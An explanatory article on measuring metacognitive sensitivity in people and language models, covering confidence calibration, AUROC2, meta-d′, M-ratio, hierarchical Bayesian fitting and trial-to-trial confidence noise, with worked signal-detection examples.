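# Measuring metacognitive sensitivity across tasks, in people and in AI agents

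## What is metacognitive sensitivity, and what would make a measure of it independent of the task?

Metacognition is the capacity to monitor and evaluate one's own thinking. Metacognitive sensitivity, one measurable part of it, is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. In the usual experiment, a participant answers a question on each trial and then rates their confidence in the answer. For example, they might see a striped patch on a screen for a tenth of a second, report whether it tilts left or right, and rate their confidence from 1 to 4. After a few hundred trials, the experimenter measures metacognitive sensitivity from the relation between the confidence ratings and whether each answer was right.

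Psychologists call the answer about the patch a type 1 judgement and the rating of confidence in that answer a type 2 judgement. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, describes an "actor" who answers and a "rater" who judges the answer, though both are the same individual. The distinction is useful because the two may have different information. Some of the evidence behind the answer may have faded by the time of the rating, and sometimes the rater has more information, as when people realise they have just pressed the wrong key.

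The same two steps work with a large language model. An experimenter can ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers (verbalised confidence) or derive it from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer (token-probability confidence). *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) uses the same terms for people and models.

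Asking people once how good they are does not measure their metacognitive sensitivity. Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, explain why, using a questionnaire item that asks how your memory compares with a year ago. A person with a good memory and accurate self-knowledge will give a high rating, but so may a person with a poor memory whose self-knowledge is too poor to notice the decline. To tell them apart, the experimenter needs many answers from each person, each with its own confidence rating.

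### Bias, calibration, sensitivity and efficiency

Confidence ratings have several properties that are easy to confuse, partly because authors use the same words for different things. Metacognitive bias is the tendency to report high or low confidence regardless of accuracy. Its simplest measure is the average rating. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so answers rated 80% should be right 80% of the time. It applies only when the ratings are probabilities. Anyone can check a rating of 70% against the record, but a rating of "4" means little outside the experiment, as Fleming and Lau (2014) point out in *How to measure metacognition*. They list calibration among the other names for bias, but someone whose average rating equals their average accuracy can still be badly calibrated if they are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

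Sensitivity differs from calibration, as two extreme cases show. In an example Dayan takes from the statistician Dawid, it rains on 30% of days in a town, and the local forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every day. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, describe the opposite case, a participant who reports 100% confidence after every right answer and 99% after every wrong one. Sensitivity is perfect because confidence is always higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but calibration is very poor because the participant is 99% sure of answers that are always wrong.

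Both failings can mislead a user who has to act on the stated number, but they differ in how easily someone else can correct them. A listener who learns the second participant's habits can interpret "99%" as "wrong" without losing any information. The forecaster's announcements can't be reinterpreted in this way because they carry no information about which days will be wet. This is one reason to measure sensitivity separately from calibration.

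The sensitivity a rater can achieve depends on the actor's performance, which the rater does not control. Metacognitive efficiency is metacognitive sensitivity relative to the level that the observer's task performance makes possible. Working out that level requires a model of how right and wrong answers arise, and the standard one is signal detection theory.

### Signal detection theory in brief

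Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, assumes that each stimulus produces in the observer a single number, the internal evidence, and that this number varies from trial to trial even when the stimulus stays the same. The two kinds of stimulus are called S1 and S2 (left and right tilt, or "no signal" and "signal"). In the standard version, the evidence from each kind follows a normal distribution, the two distributions have the same standard deviation, and the S2 distribution has the higher mean. The distance between the means, in units of that standard deviation, is d′ ("d-prime"), the measure of type 1 sensitivity. The observer answers "S2" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, the criterion c, and makes errors because the distributions overlap.

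An experimenter cannot see the evidence but can recover both quantities from two proportions. The hit rate H is the share of S2 stimuli that the observer calls "S2". The false-alarm rate F is the share of S1 stimuli that the observer also calls "S2". Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve: z(0.50) is 0, and z(0.84) is about 1, since 84% of a normal distribution lies below one standard deviation above the mean. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, works through a case with 60 signal trials and 60 trials without a signal. The observer says "yes" on 47 of the signal trials and on 21 of the others, so H is 0.783 and F is 0.35. The z values are 0.784 and −0.385. Subtracting gives d′ = 1.17, and the second formula gives c = −0.20. Here zero is the point where the two curves cross, so a negative criterion means that this observer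 leans slightly towards "yes". (Landy counts the criterion from the mean of the no-signal distribution instead, which makes the same cut-off 0.385.)

Having two numbers separates ability from inclination. Landy's observer is right on 72% of trials. If the observer became very reluctant to say "yes" and moved the criterion to +1, hits would drop to 34%, false alarms to 6% and overall accuracy to 64%, but d′ would stay the same. People shift their criterion when the consequences of errors change, and with good reason, because a baggage screener who misses a bomb has made a far worse mistake than one who opens a harmless suitcase.

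An answer is little better than a guess when the evidence falls close to the criterion, c, and is more likely to be right the further the evidence falls from it. An observer can therefore rate confidence by adding cut-offs on either side of c and reporting high confidence only when the evidence falls outside them.

### The raw measures

If confidence is rated only as high or low, two more proportions summarize the data. *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2014) defines the type 2 hit rate as the share of correct answers given with high confidence, and the type 2 false-alarm rate as the share of errors given with high confidence. An observer has some metacognitive sensitivity if the type 2 hit rate exceeds the type 2 false-alarm rate. Researchers have combined the two rates into one number in several ways.

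AUROC2, the area under the type 2 receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly picked correct answer has more confidence than a randomly picked error, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 when confidence is unrelated to accuracy and 1 when every correct answer has more confidence than every error. The curve plots type 2 hits against type 2 false alarms. On a four-point scale, the experimenter first treats ratings of 2 and above as "high", then 3 and above, then only 4, and each cutoff adds a point to the curve. In an example from Steyvers and Peters, GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, scored 0.778 on multiple-choice questions, which is moderate sensitivity. The model was also overconfident, so its calibration was poor.

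Gamma, which is common in memory research, uses the same pairs but discards ties. It is the difference between the number of pairs in which the correct answer has higher confidence and the number in which the error does, divided by the sum of those two numbers. Phi is the Pearson correlation between accuracy, coded 1 or 0, and confidence. The confidence gap is the average confidence on correct answers minus the average on errors. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* uses other names, "resolution" for gamma and "discrimination" for the confidence gap.

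Two other scores are common in computer science and weather forecasting, but neither measures sensitivity alone. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers with similar stated confidence. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower Brier scores are better, and both calibration and sensitivity affect them.

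Two people who each get 60 of 100 questions right show how far apart these scores can be. One copies the forecaster and reports 60% confidence every time. The other reports 100% on the right answers and 99% on the wrong ones.

| Score | Always reports 60% | Reports 100% or 99% |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC2 (higher is better) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.40 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.39 |

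Expected calibration error and the Brier score both give the better result to the person whose ratings do not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. A study that reports only these scores therefore does not establish how metacognitively sensitive someone is. Some recent studies of language models measure both calibration and sensitivity. For example, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports the Brier score and expected calibration error for calibration, and AUROC2 for sensitivity.

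### Why an easier task raises the raw measures

Maniscalco and Lau work out the case where d′ is 2 for an observer whose confidence uses all the evidence that went into the answer and adds no noise of its own. The evidence has a mean of −1 for S1 stimuli and +1 for S2 stimuli. The criterion c is 0, so the observer answers "S2" when the evidence is above 0, and reports high confidence when it is above +1 or below −1. Of the S2 stimuli, 84% produce evidence above 0 and are answered correctly, and 50% produce evidence above 1. The observer therefore reports high confidence in 0.50/0.84, or 59%, of correct "S2" answers. Of the S1 stimuli, 15.9% produce evidence above 0 and are answered incorrectly, but only 2.3% produce evidence above 1, so the observer reports high confidence in 14% of incorrect "S2" answers. By symmetry, the figures are the same for "S1" answers.

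This is also the best the observer can do. Maniscalco and Lau show that with asymmetric cut-offs, at −1.5 and +0.76, the observer is still highly confident in 14% of its errors but in only 54% of its correct answers.

Now make the task harder, so that d′ is 1, and leave the observer's rule alone. The same formulas give 45% for correct answers and 22% for errors. The raw measures follow by arithmetic:

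| | d′ = 1 | d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 69% | 84% |
| High confidence among correct answers | 45% | 59% |
| High confidence among errors | 22% | 14% |
| AUROC2 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Gamma | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Phi | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Confidence gap (high = 1, low = 0) | 0.23 | 0.45 |

Self-monitoring is perfect in both columns, but every measure is higher in the second because a larger share of its errors fall close to the criterion, where confidence is low. When the two kinds of stimulus are far apart, noise seldom carries the evidence much past the criterion on the wrong side. When the stimuli are close together, more of the errors fall far from the criterion, and the observer can't distinguish them from correct answers. At the extreme, with d′ = 0, every correct answer is due to chance. The observer would then be highly confident in 32% of correct answers and 32% of errors,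 and better introspection could not separate the two.

Moving the cut-offs away from ±1 does not remove the effect, even though evidence of that strength means an 88% chance of being right in the easy task and only 73% in the hard one. Fleming and Lau note that an ideal observer's type 2 curves at different levels of d′ do not overlap. So for any given rate of high-confidence errors, the ideal observer has a lower type 2 hit rate on the harder task.

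The cut-offs do matter because of bias. Phi and gamma both shift when a person prefers one end of the scale. Fleming and Lau give the example of someone too shy to claim high confidence, whose ratings are a poor guide to their insight. AUROC2 should be immune to this bias when it is computed from the full curve, and *Measuring metacognitive performance* counts this as its main advantage over correlations, but a coarse scale yields only part of the curve. If the ideal observer at d′ = 2 reserved high confidence for evidence beyond ±2, the two-level AUROC2 would fall from 0.73 to 0.59 and gamma would rise from 0.79 to 0.93, even though the observer's insight had not changed.

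The effect of difficulty is just as clear in data as in theory. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared easier and harder trials in three human datasets with a total of 970 participants, and found that AUROC2, gamma, phi and the confidence gap were higher on the easier trials in all three. Servajean and Servajean found that AUROC2 also rose with d′ when three language models did three different sorting tasks. A difference in a raw measure between two groups, tasks or models may therefore reflect only a difference in accuracy.

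### Three kinds of independence

A better measure should, first of all, be independent of performance. The memory researcher Thomas Nelson, whom Fleming and Lau quote, asked that no relation between metacognitive accuracy and memory accuracy be built into the measure. More skilled people may in fact be better at monitoring themselves, but only a measure without a built-in relation could show whether they are. Kruger and Dunning, for example, found that the weakest performers misjudge themselves the most. Fleming and Lau observe that the ideal-observer model already predicts noisier self-assessment from weaker performers, so the finding alone cannot establish that low skill damages insight as well.

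Requiring a measure to be independent of the task also has limits. Rahnev argues that changing a picture's contrast should not affect a person's metacognitive ability, but that a second task that loads memory might really impair it, and a measure should register that impairment. AUROC2 is also undefined when all answers are correct or all are wrong, because it measures how well confidence separates correct answers from errors.

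Experimenters can make comparisons of AUROC2 less dependent on the task by first adjusting the difficulty until everyone performs equally well. Katyal and Fleming warn that the usual adjusting procedure mixes easier and harder trials, so participants can use the visible difficulty as a cue to confidence. The main alternative is to correct the measure by calculation, as meta-d′ does by expressing metacognitive sensitivity in the units of d′.

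A separate requirement is that the measure be independent of the task's format, because the score can change with whether a task offers two choices, many choices, or an open answer. For example, a person might know half the facts in a quiz, know which half, and guess the rest. With open questions, practically all the guesses fail, and AUROC2 is 1. With four options, a quarter of the guesses are correct but made with low confidence, so AUROC2 drops to 0.90. With two options, it is 0.83. The person's knowledge and self-knowledge are the same in all three formats. Here the score falls as the percentage of correct answers rises, so a correction designed for differences in difficulty might not fix the problem.

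A task's format also limits which measures researchers can compute. Katyal and Fleming note that correlations such as gamma and phi suit any task. So does AUROC2, because these measures need only a confidence rating and whether the answer was right. Most measures that correct for performance need more. Rahnev compared 17 measures using only two-choice data, because most of them apply to nothing else. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) avoids meta-d′ for open questions on the grounds that they lack the choice between two alternatives that the type 1 part of the model describes. Researchers can relabel open answers as "correct" and "incorrect" and run the calculation anyway, but Servajean and Servajean caution that its assumptions may then no longer hold. The measures that are easiest to use across formats are therefore the ones that task performance distorts. This is a problem for research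 on language models, because people mostly ask them open questions.

Whether metacognitive sensitivity is independent of subject matter is an empirical question that no formula can settle in advance. Even with a measure free of both problems, the people with the best insight into their performance on vision tasks might not have the best insight in memory or general knowledge. The hypothesis that insight in one subject goes with insight in others is called domain generality, and Rahnev describes it as hotly debated. Testing it still requires a good measure. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* points out that gamma and AUROC2 can produce spurious correlations between domains, because people who do well at both tasks get higher scores on both, whether or not their self-monitoring has anything in common. A poor measure can also produce false differences between domains. *Agentic Large Language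 Models* (2026) reports that the metacognitive sensitivity of language models varies across tasks and domains, but a raw measure would vary in that way even for a model with perfect self-monitoring if some subjects were harder for it than others.

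## How does meta-d′ correct for task performance?

Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, designed meta-d′ to separate how well people rate their answers from how easy the task is. For any d′, signal detection theory predicts the ratings of an ideal observer, whose confidence uses all the evidence. Meta-d′ is the d′ at which an ideal observer would have given the ratings a person actually gave. If meta-d′ equals the person's real d′, the ratings are as good as the performance allows. If it is lower, the ratings miss some of the information that went into the answers.

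Putting the type 2 hit and false-alarm rates straight into the formula for d′ would be simpler, but the result depends too much on where the observer sets the cut-offs. Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013), in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, calculated this "type 2 d′" for an ideal observer whose real d′ is 1. It is 0.40 with one reasonable choice of cut-offs and 0.95 with another, although the observer uses all the evidence both times. The formula fails because it assumes that the evidence behind correct answers follows one normal curve and the evidence behind errors another, when each is only a piece of a normal curve, cut off at the criterion. Meta-d′ instead assumes a normal curve for each of the two stimuli and derives the pieces from those curves.

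### A worked case

Suppose an observer sees 10,000 stimuli of each kind and rates confidence as high or low. (No real experiment is this long, but the size keeps rounding out of the way.) The fit needs only a table of counts:

| | "S1", high confidence | "S1", low | "S2", low | "S2", high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 shown | 3,754 | 4,659 | 1,243 | 344 |
| S2 shown | 344 | 1,243 | 4,659 | 3,754 |

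Ignoring confidence, the observer answered "S2" on 84.1% of S2 trials and 15.9% of S1 trials, so d′ is 2 and c is 0. Of the 8,413 correct "S2" answers, 3,754 had high confidence, so the type 2 hit rate is 44.6%. Of the 1,587 wrong "S2" answers, 344 had high confidence, so the type 2 false-alarm rate is 21.7%. The table is symmetrical, so the rates for "S1" answers are the same.

For an ideal observer who gives high confidence to "S2" answers when the evidence exceeds a cut-off k, the predicted rates are

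type 2 hit rate = [1 − Φ(k − d′/2)] / [1 − Φ(c − d′/2)]

type 2 false-alarm rate = [1 − Φ(k + d′/2)] / [1 − Φ(c + d′/2)]

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The top line of each fraction is the share of trials with evidence beyond the confidence cut-off, and the bottom line is the share with evidence beyond the criterion. For each candidate d′, one can choose the cut-offs that reproduce the observed 21.7% and then see what hit rate follows:

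| d′ of the ideal observer | Confidence cut-offs | High confidence among errors | High confidence among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1.24 | 21.7% | 22% |
| 0.5 | ±1.11 | 21.7% | 33% |
| 1 | ±1.00 | 21.7% | 45% |
| 1.5 | ±0.90 | 21.7% | 57% |
| 2 | ±0.82 | 21.7% | 68% |

The observed hit rate, the share of correct answers given high confidence, is 44.6%, so meta-d′ is 1. With a d′ of 2, the observer could have given high confidence to 68% of correct answers with the same rate of confident errors. The observer gets 84% of answers right, but their ratings match those of an ideal observer who gets 69% right. The cut-offs of ±1 belong to the ideal observer, and the real observer's cut-offs can't be determined from the fit.

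### Fitting real data

Real tables are less tidy because people use scales with more than two levels, favour one answer, and place their cut-offs unevenly, and because every count includes random variation. Maniscalco and Lau describe the full procedure in their 2014 chapter.

Estimating meta-d′ requires separate type 2 rates for "S1" and "S2" answers. When confidence is rated only as high or low, there are three unknowns, namely meta-d′ and a confidence cut-off on each side of the criterion. Two overall rates are too few to determine them, but separate rates for each answer provide four numbers.

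This choice affects what counts as poor metacognition. In the first section, lopsided cut-offs lowered the type 2 hit rate of an ideal observer with a d′ of 2. That observer's type 2 hit and false-alarm rates are 37% and 4% when it answers "S1", and 71% and 25% when it answers "S2". An ideal observer with a d′ of 2 can produce both pairs, so meta-d′ stays at 2 and the lopsidedness is treated as a result of where the observer puts the cut-offs. Maniscalco and Lau acknowledge that it could also be treated as a loss of sensitivity, and they consider the choice a substantive question. A researcher who sees it as a loss of sensitivity would want a measure based on the overall curve.

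The fit also has to set the imaginary observer's type 1 criterion. If the criterion were free to move, meta-d′ would no longer be the only parameter for sensitivity, so Maniscalco and Lau fix it to match the real observer's bias. There are several ways to match bias, and they hold constant the relative criterion, c′ = c/d′, so the imaginary observer's criterion always equals meta-d′ × c/d′. For example, a real observer with a d′ of 3 and a criterion of 1 calls 69% of S2 stimuli "S2". If the imaginary observer has a d′ of 1, its criterion is 1/3. Both criteria are two-thirds of the way from the midpoint to the S2 mean, and the imaginary observer calls 57% of S2 stimuli "S2". Keeping the criterion at 1 would lower that share to 31%. Keeping the likelihood ratio at the criterion (how much likelier evidence of that strength is under S2 than under S1) would move the criterion to 3, and the imaginary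 observer would almost never answer "S2".

The confidence cut-offs must stay in order, with those for higher ratings further from the criterion. A four-point scale needs three cut-offs on each side, so the fit has seven free parameters: six cut-offs and meta-d′. They usually cannot reproduce every rate exactly, and the computer searches for the values that make the observed counts most likely. It maximises

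log L = Σ n(y, s, r) × log P(y | s, r)

where n(y, s, r) is the number of times the observer gave rating y after answering r to stimulus s, and P(y | s, r) is the predicted probability of that rating. To predict it, one takes the area under the stimulus's curve between two neighbouring cut-offs and divides it by the whole area on that side of the criterion. Because every probability is conditional on the answer, the fit does not reward or penalise the imaginary observer for being right more or less often than the real one.

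A hundred trials can leave real doubt about whether an observer is ideal or only half as sensitive as the task allows. In the worked case, with 100 trials in the same proportions as the table, the ratings are only about five times as likely under a meta-d′ of 1 as under a meta-d′ of 2, using the best-fitting cut-offs for each value. With 400 trials, they are more than 700 times as likely.

### The ratio, its logarithm and the difference

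The usual way to compare meta-d′ with d′ is to divide:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

In the worked case, meta-d′/d′ is 1/2, or 0.5. Researchers interpret this ratio as metacognitive efficiency, and Katyal and Fleming describe it as the field's gold standard. Many use its logarithm, which treats halving and doubling as equal steps in opposite directions. Log 0.5 is −0.69, log 2 is 0.69, and the ideal value is log 1 = 0. If two participants have ratios of 0.5 and 2, their average ratio is 1.25, which looks better than ideal, but their average logarithm is 0.

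The alternative to the ratio is to subtract d′ from meta-d′. In the worked case, the difference is −1, a shortfall of one standard deviation of the internal noise. The ratio and the difference can rank people differently. Someone with a d′ of 3 and a meta-d′ of 2 has the same difference, −1, as someone with a d′ of 1.2 and a meta-d′ of 0.2, but their ratios are 0.67 and 0.17. In *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, Maniscalco offers both measures as ways to take task performance into account.

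Meta-d′ alone is sometimes the right measure. Maniscalco and Lau compare two observers who both have a meta-d′ of 1, one with a d′ of 1 and the other with a d′ of 2. Their confidence ratings separate right from wrong answers equally well, so both are equally useful to a listener who wants to know which answers to trust. But only the first observer is as good at self-monitoring as the task allows.

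In the experiment that accompanied the 2012 proposal, people judged which of two intervals contained a visual target. Their metacognitive sensitivity was close to the ideal but significantly below it.

### How meta-d′ behaves when the observer is not ideal

Meta-d′ equals d′ by construction for an ideal observer, wherever the cut-offs lie. A harder test is whether it stays steady across cut-offs, and falls or rises as it should, when the ratings draw on worse or better evidence than the answers did. Maniscalco and Lau simulated ten million trials from an observer with a d′ of 2 who answers from the original evidence but rates confidence from a noisier copy. The added noise had a standard deviation of 1, the same as the noise already in the evidence. The fit gave a meta-d′ of 1.07 and closely reproduced the distribution of ratings.

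Barrett and colleagues calculated meta-d′ for a wider range of cases. In one, the evidence decays between answer and rating, as a memory might, so that its average drifts towards the "no signal" value and it becomes noisier. In another, more evidence arrives after the answer. Meta-d′ was below d′ in the first case and above it in the second. It varied a little as they moved the criterion and the confidence cut-offs, but far less than type 2 d′ does even for an ideal observer. They used two versions of meta-d′, one fitted by least squares and one that averages separate estimates for the two answers. They did not analyse the maximum-likelihood version described above but expected it to behave similarly.

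They then dropped the assumption that the two stimuli produce equally variable evidence, and gave evidence from the signal twice the standard deviation of evidence from the other stimulus. Meta-d′ became more variable, and its two versions sometimes disagreed slightly, but in almost all cases it was still below d′ for decaying evidence and above d′ for growing evidence.

The size of the M-ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′) can mislead when evidence for the two stimuli, S1 and S2, varies by different amounts. Maniscalco and Lau simulated an observer for whom S1 evidence had 0.7 times the standard deviation of S2 evidence, and who used the same evidence for answer and rating with no added noise. The standard analysis, which assumes equal variance, gave a d′ of 1.7 and a meta-d′ of 1.47. The M-ratio was therefore 0.86, even though the rating used all the evidence behind the answer. When they fitted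 the two answers separately, meta-d′ was 1.05 for "S1" and 2.40 for "S2", as if the observer had poor insight into its "S1" answers and good insight into its "S2" answers.

A metacognitive weakness can also look like unequal variance. In a further simulation, the two stimuli had equal variance, but noise degraded the ratings after "S1" answers only. A model with unequal variances and no special metacognitive weakness reproduced the main pattern. Confidence ratings alone therefore give little basis for deciding whether the variances are unequal or self-monitoring is worse after one of the answers. Maniscalco advises assuming equal variance unless an experimenter can measure the variances independently, for example by changing how often each stimulus appears or the penalty for errors. Barrett and colleagues suggest that equal variance may be a safer assumption when people tell two stimuli apart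 than when they report whether a stimulus is present. A difference in M-ratio between these two kinds of task is therefore weak evidence of a difference in self-monitoring.

### Few trials, and the hierarchical version

Even when the model is right, meta-d′ is harder to estimate than d′. Errors are scarcer than correct responses, and a good rater seldom gives them high confidence, so some cells of the table are nearly empty. Barrett and colleagues simulated participants with 50 trials each and found that estimates of meta-d′ were biased and more scattered than those of d′. They also found that meta-d′ becomes unstable when rates approach 0 or 1, because a small change in a proportion there produces a large change in its z value. They propose excluding participants with any rate below 0.05 or above 0.95, including the type 1 rates of the imaginary ideal observer. With 50 trials, that rule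 made the average estimate too low, while excluding only participants with rates of exactly 0 or 1 made it too high. In another example with 300 trials, the bias was roughly zero under either rule.

Patients and people in brain scanners often cannot do many trials. Researchers usually fit each person separately and then run a t-test on the estimates, which gives imprecise estimates the same weight as precise ones. *HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017) instead fits everyone at once in a hierarchical Bayesian model. It treats each person's log M-ratio as a draw from a normal distribution for the group, and estimates the group's mean and spread together with the individual values. A person whose data fit many values of M-ratio about equally well has little influence on the group mean, and the group's data narrow the range of plausible values for that person. Separate fits also often require adding a small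 number to every cell of the response counts to deal with empty cells, which can bias the result. The Bayesian model handles zeros without this correction.

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution of the values considered plausible before seeing the data. Fleming's prior for the group's mean log M-ratio is centred on 0, the ideal value, and is wide enough to cover 167 estimates from earlier experiments in his laboratory. The model combines this prior with the counts to give a posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each value is given both. The posterior has no simple formula, so the software draws thousands of sets of parameter values from it, using a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. It runs several independent chains, discards the early draws from each, and lets the user check that the chains agree.

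Removing the lowest and highest 2.5% of the draws for the group's M-ratio leaves a 95% credible interval. Given the model and the prior, the value lies in this range with 95% probability. Some researchers prefer the highest-density interval, the shortest range that contains 95% of the draws. To compare two groups, researchers compute the difference between their means in each draw and check whether the interval for that difference includes zero. Fleming warns against using the individual estimates from the hierarchical model in an ordinary t-test, because each estimate already depends on everyone else's data.

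As an example, he compared seven patients who had damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex with 19 healthy people. Participants judged which of two patches contained more dots. The patients had lower metacognitive efficiency, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The estimate for the patient group was less certain, as expected with only seven people.

Fleming tested the method on simulated groups of 20 people with a known M-ratio. When each person had fewer than about 200 trials, fitting each person separately and then running a t-test too often found a difference from the true value. The hierarchical model kept these false positives under control with as few as about 50 trials per person. Fleming also simulated true ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 to check that the model wasn't simply pulling estimates towards the prior, which would help when the true ratio is 1 but hurt otherwise.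 The model recovered those ratios too. However, when d′ was high and each person had only about 20 trials, every method overestimated the M-ratio. Pooling data across a group partly makes up for having few trials per person, but the M-ratio of a single participant with 50 trials is still very uncertain.

### Ratios near chance performance

Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives an unreliable ratio when d′ is small. Suppose an observer with ideal self-monitoring has a true d′ of 0.2 and completes 100 trials with each stimulus. The standard error of the estimated d′ is about 0.178, so an estimate anywhere from 0.022 to 0.378 would be unremarkable. Even if meta-d′ came out at exactly 0.2, the ratio would range from about 0.5 to about 9. With a true d′ of 2 and the same number of trials, an error of one standard error in d′ would only move the ratio to about 0.9 or 1.1.

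The relative criterion, c/d′, adds to the problem because it also divides by the small d′. If the estimated d′ or meta-d′ falls below zero, the ratio meta-d′/d′ can turn negative, and its logarithm is then undefined. In Fleming's simulations, the separate fits also severely underestimate the average ratio when d′ is low and there are fewer than about 100 trials. This matters for research on barely visible stimuli, where d′ is low by design and researchers can easily take a low ratio as a sign that people lack insight into what they saw.

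The difference, meta-d′ − d′, does not become extremely large when d′ is close to zero, as the ratio meta-d′/d′ can. Fleming considers a measure of sensitivity such as meta-d′ or AUROC2 sufficient if the question is only whether someone has any metacognition when performance is near chance.

### What a ratio above 1 means

An ideal observer who rates confidence using all the evidence that went into the answer, and nothing else, has an M-ratio of 1. The ratio can exceed 1 when ratings also draw on other information. Servajean and Servajean note that a person can gather further information between answering and rating, which can make the ratings better than "optimal". Fleming lists other possible sources, including continued processing of the stimulus, hunches, and knowledge of other influences on one's performance. Barrett and colleagues suggest that their case of growing evidence might apply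 when people have to answer very quickly but can take their time over the rating.

Even a little information that arrives after the answer can raise meta-d′ substantially. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1 and confidence cut-offs at ±1 gives high confidence to 44.6% of correct answers and 21.7% of errors. If the observer also notices a third of the errors just after answering and rates all of those low, high confidence among errors falls to 14.4%, and nothing else changes. An ideal observer without this late information would need a d′ of about 1.4 to give the same ratings, so meta-d′ is about 1.4. Because the actual d′ is 1, the M-ratio is also about 1.4.

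Late evidence is one possible explanation for ratios above 1. *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex* raises another, that answers and confidence rest on partly parallel streams of processing, so that each has some information the other lacks. *Overlapping yet dissociable contributions of superiority illusion features to Ponzo illusion strength* calls such ratios "superefficiency" and describes the phenomenon as not well understood. Some high ratios have nothing to do with the observer's information and can come from too few trials, unequal variance (as in the meta-d′ of 2.40 against a d′ of 1.7 above), or the mixing of easy and hard trials (explained in the first section).

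An M-ratio of 1 does not prove that someone rates confidence from exactly the evidence behind the answer. Noise in the ratings lowers the ratio and evidence that arrives after the answer raises it, so a person with a lot of both could still have a ratio of 1. M-ratio can fairly be described as the share of available information used only if no new information arrives after the answer.

### The assumptions behind the correction

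Meta-d′ uses a model to correct for performance, so the correction depends on how well the model's assumptions hold. The task must have two kinds of stimulus and two possible answers. The evidence from each kind of stimulus must follow a normal distribution, in practice with equal variance. The ideal observer must use a single evidence scale for both answer and confidence. Fleming adds that the criteria must stay constant over the experiment, but other studies suggest that people adjust them from one trial to the next.

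The main limit on where researchers can use meta-d′ is that it requires a task with two possible answers. Fleming suggests that AUROC2 may be preferable for tasks with more alternatives. Researchers can therefore use meta-d′ to compare easy and hard versions of a two-choice task, but not to compare a two-choice task with an open question.

Even for two-choice tasks, M-ratio is guaranteed to be independent of performance only for an ideal observer, whose ratio is 1 at every level of difficulty. If an observer loses information between answer and rating, the ratio could still change with difficulty, depending on how the loss occurs. Servajean and Servajean point to recent work that challenges the independence of M-ratio from both d′ and confidence bias, and some critics argue that the ratio depends on a hidden assumption about noise. Maniscalco and Lau call meta-d′ "descriptive but not explanatory".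 In the worked case, a noisy copy of the evidence, a fading memory or erratic use of the rating scale could each have led to a meta-d′ of 1, and we cannot identify the cause from that value alone.

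## Where does confidence lose information, and can the loss be modelled?

An M-ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′) of 0.5 shows that someone's confidence ratings are much less informative than their answers would allow, but the information could have been lost at several points between the evidence and the rating. Researchers therefore build process models, which describe mathematically how a stimulus leads to an answer and then a rating, and which assume that the loss occurs at a particular step. The size of the loss is a parameter that researchers can estimate from the ratings and use as a measure of metacognitive ability. Two of the 17 measures that Rahnev compared are of this kind: meta-noise, which describes how unsteady the confidence criteria are, and meta-uncertainty, which describes how poorly observers know the quality of their own evidence.

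### Confidence criteria that move from trial to trial

The idea of meta-noise came from an unexpected pattern in human confidence ratings, which Shekhar and Rahnev (2021) describe in *The Nature of Metacognitive Inefficiency in Perceptual Decision Making*. They took five datasets with confidence rated on a four-point scale and split the ratings into "high" and "low" in three ways, counting as high any rating above 1, any rating above 2, or only a rating of 4. An ideal observer would have an M-ratio of 1 with every cut-off. In all five datasets, the M-ratio was lower with the strictest cut-off than with the loosest.

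In an experiment by Shekhar and Rahnev, twenty people each judged the tilt of a faint striped patch 2,800 times and rated their confidence on a continuous scale from 50 to 100. The M-ratio fell steadily as the cut-off for high confidence moved from 51 to 99. It did not differ significantly between three levels of contrast, although accuracy ranged from 67% to 89%. Some of the fall was an artefact, because many people make no confident errors when the cut-off is very strict, and leaving them out of the analysis biases the average downwards. After Shekhar and Rahnev removed the cut-offs where this was likely, the decline was smaller, and at the lowest contrast it disappeared.

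They concluded that confidence becomes less reliable the further the confidence criterion lies from the criterion for the answer, and they built a model with that property. The answer arises as in standard signal detection theory: the observer says "S2" if the evidence exceeds the criterion c. The rating depends on the same evidence, but the confidence criteria change position on every trial. For "S2" answers, the i-th criterion is

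c_i = c + exp(μ_i + σ_meta × ε)

where μ_i sets the criterion's usual place, ε is a new random number on each trial from the standard normal distribution, and σ_meta is the meta-noise. The criteria for "S1" answers mirror these on the other side of c. The distance from c follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a normal one. Such a distance is never negative, so no criterion can cross to the wrong side of c. The criteria all share the same ε, so they move outwards or inwards by the same factor and keep their order.

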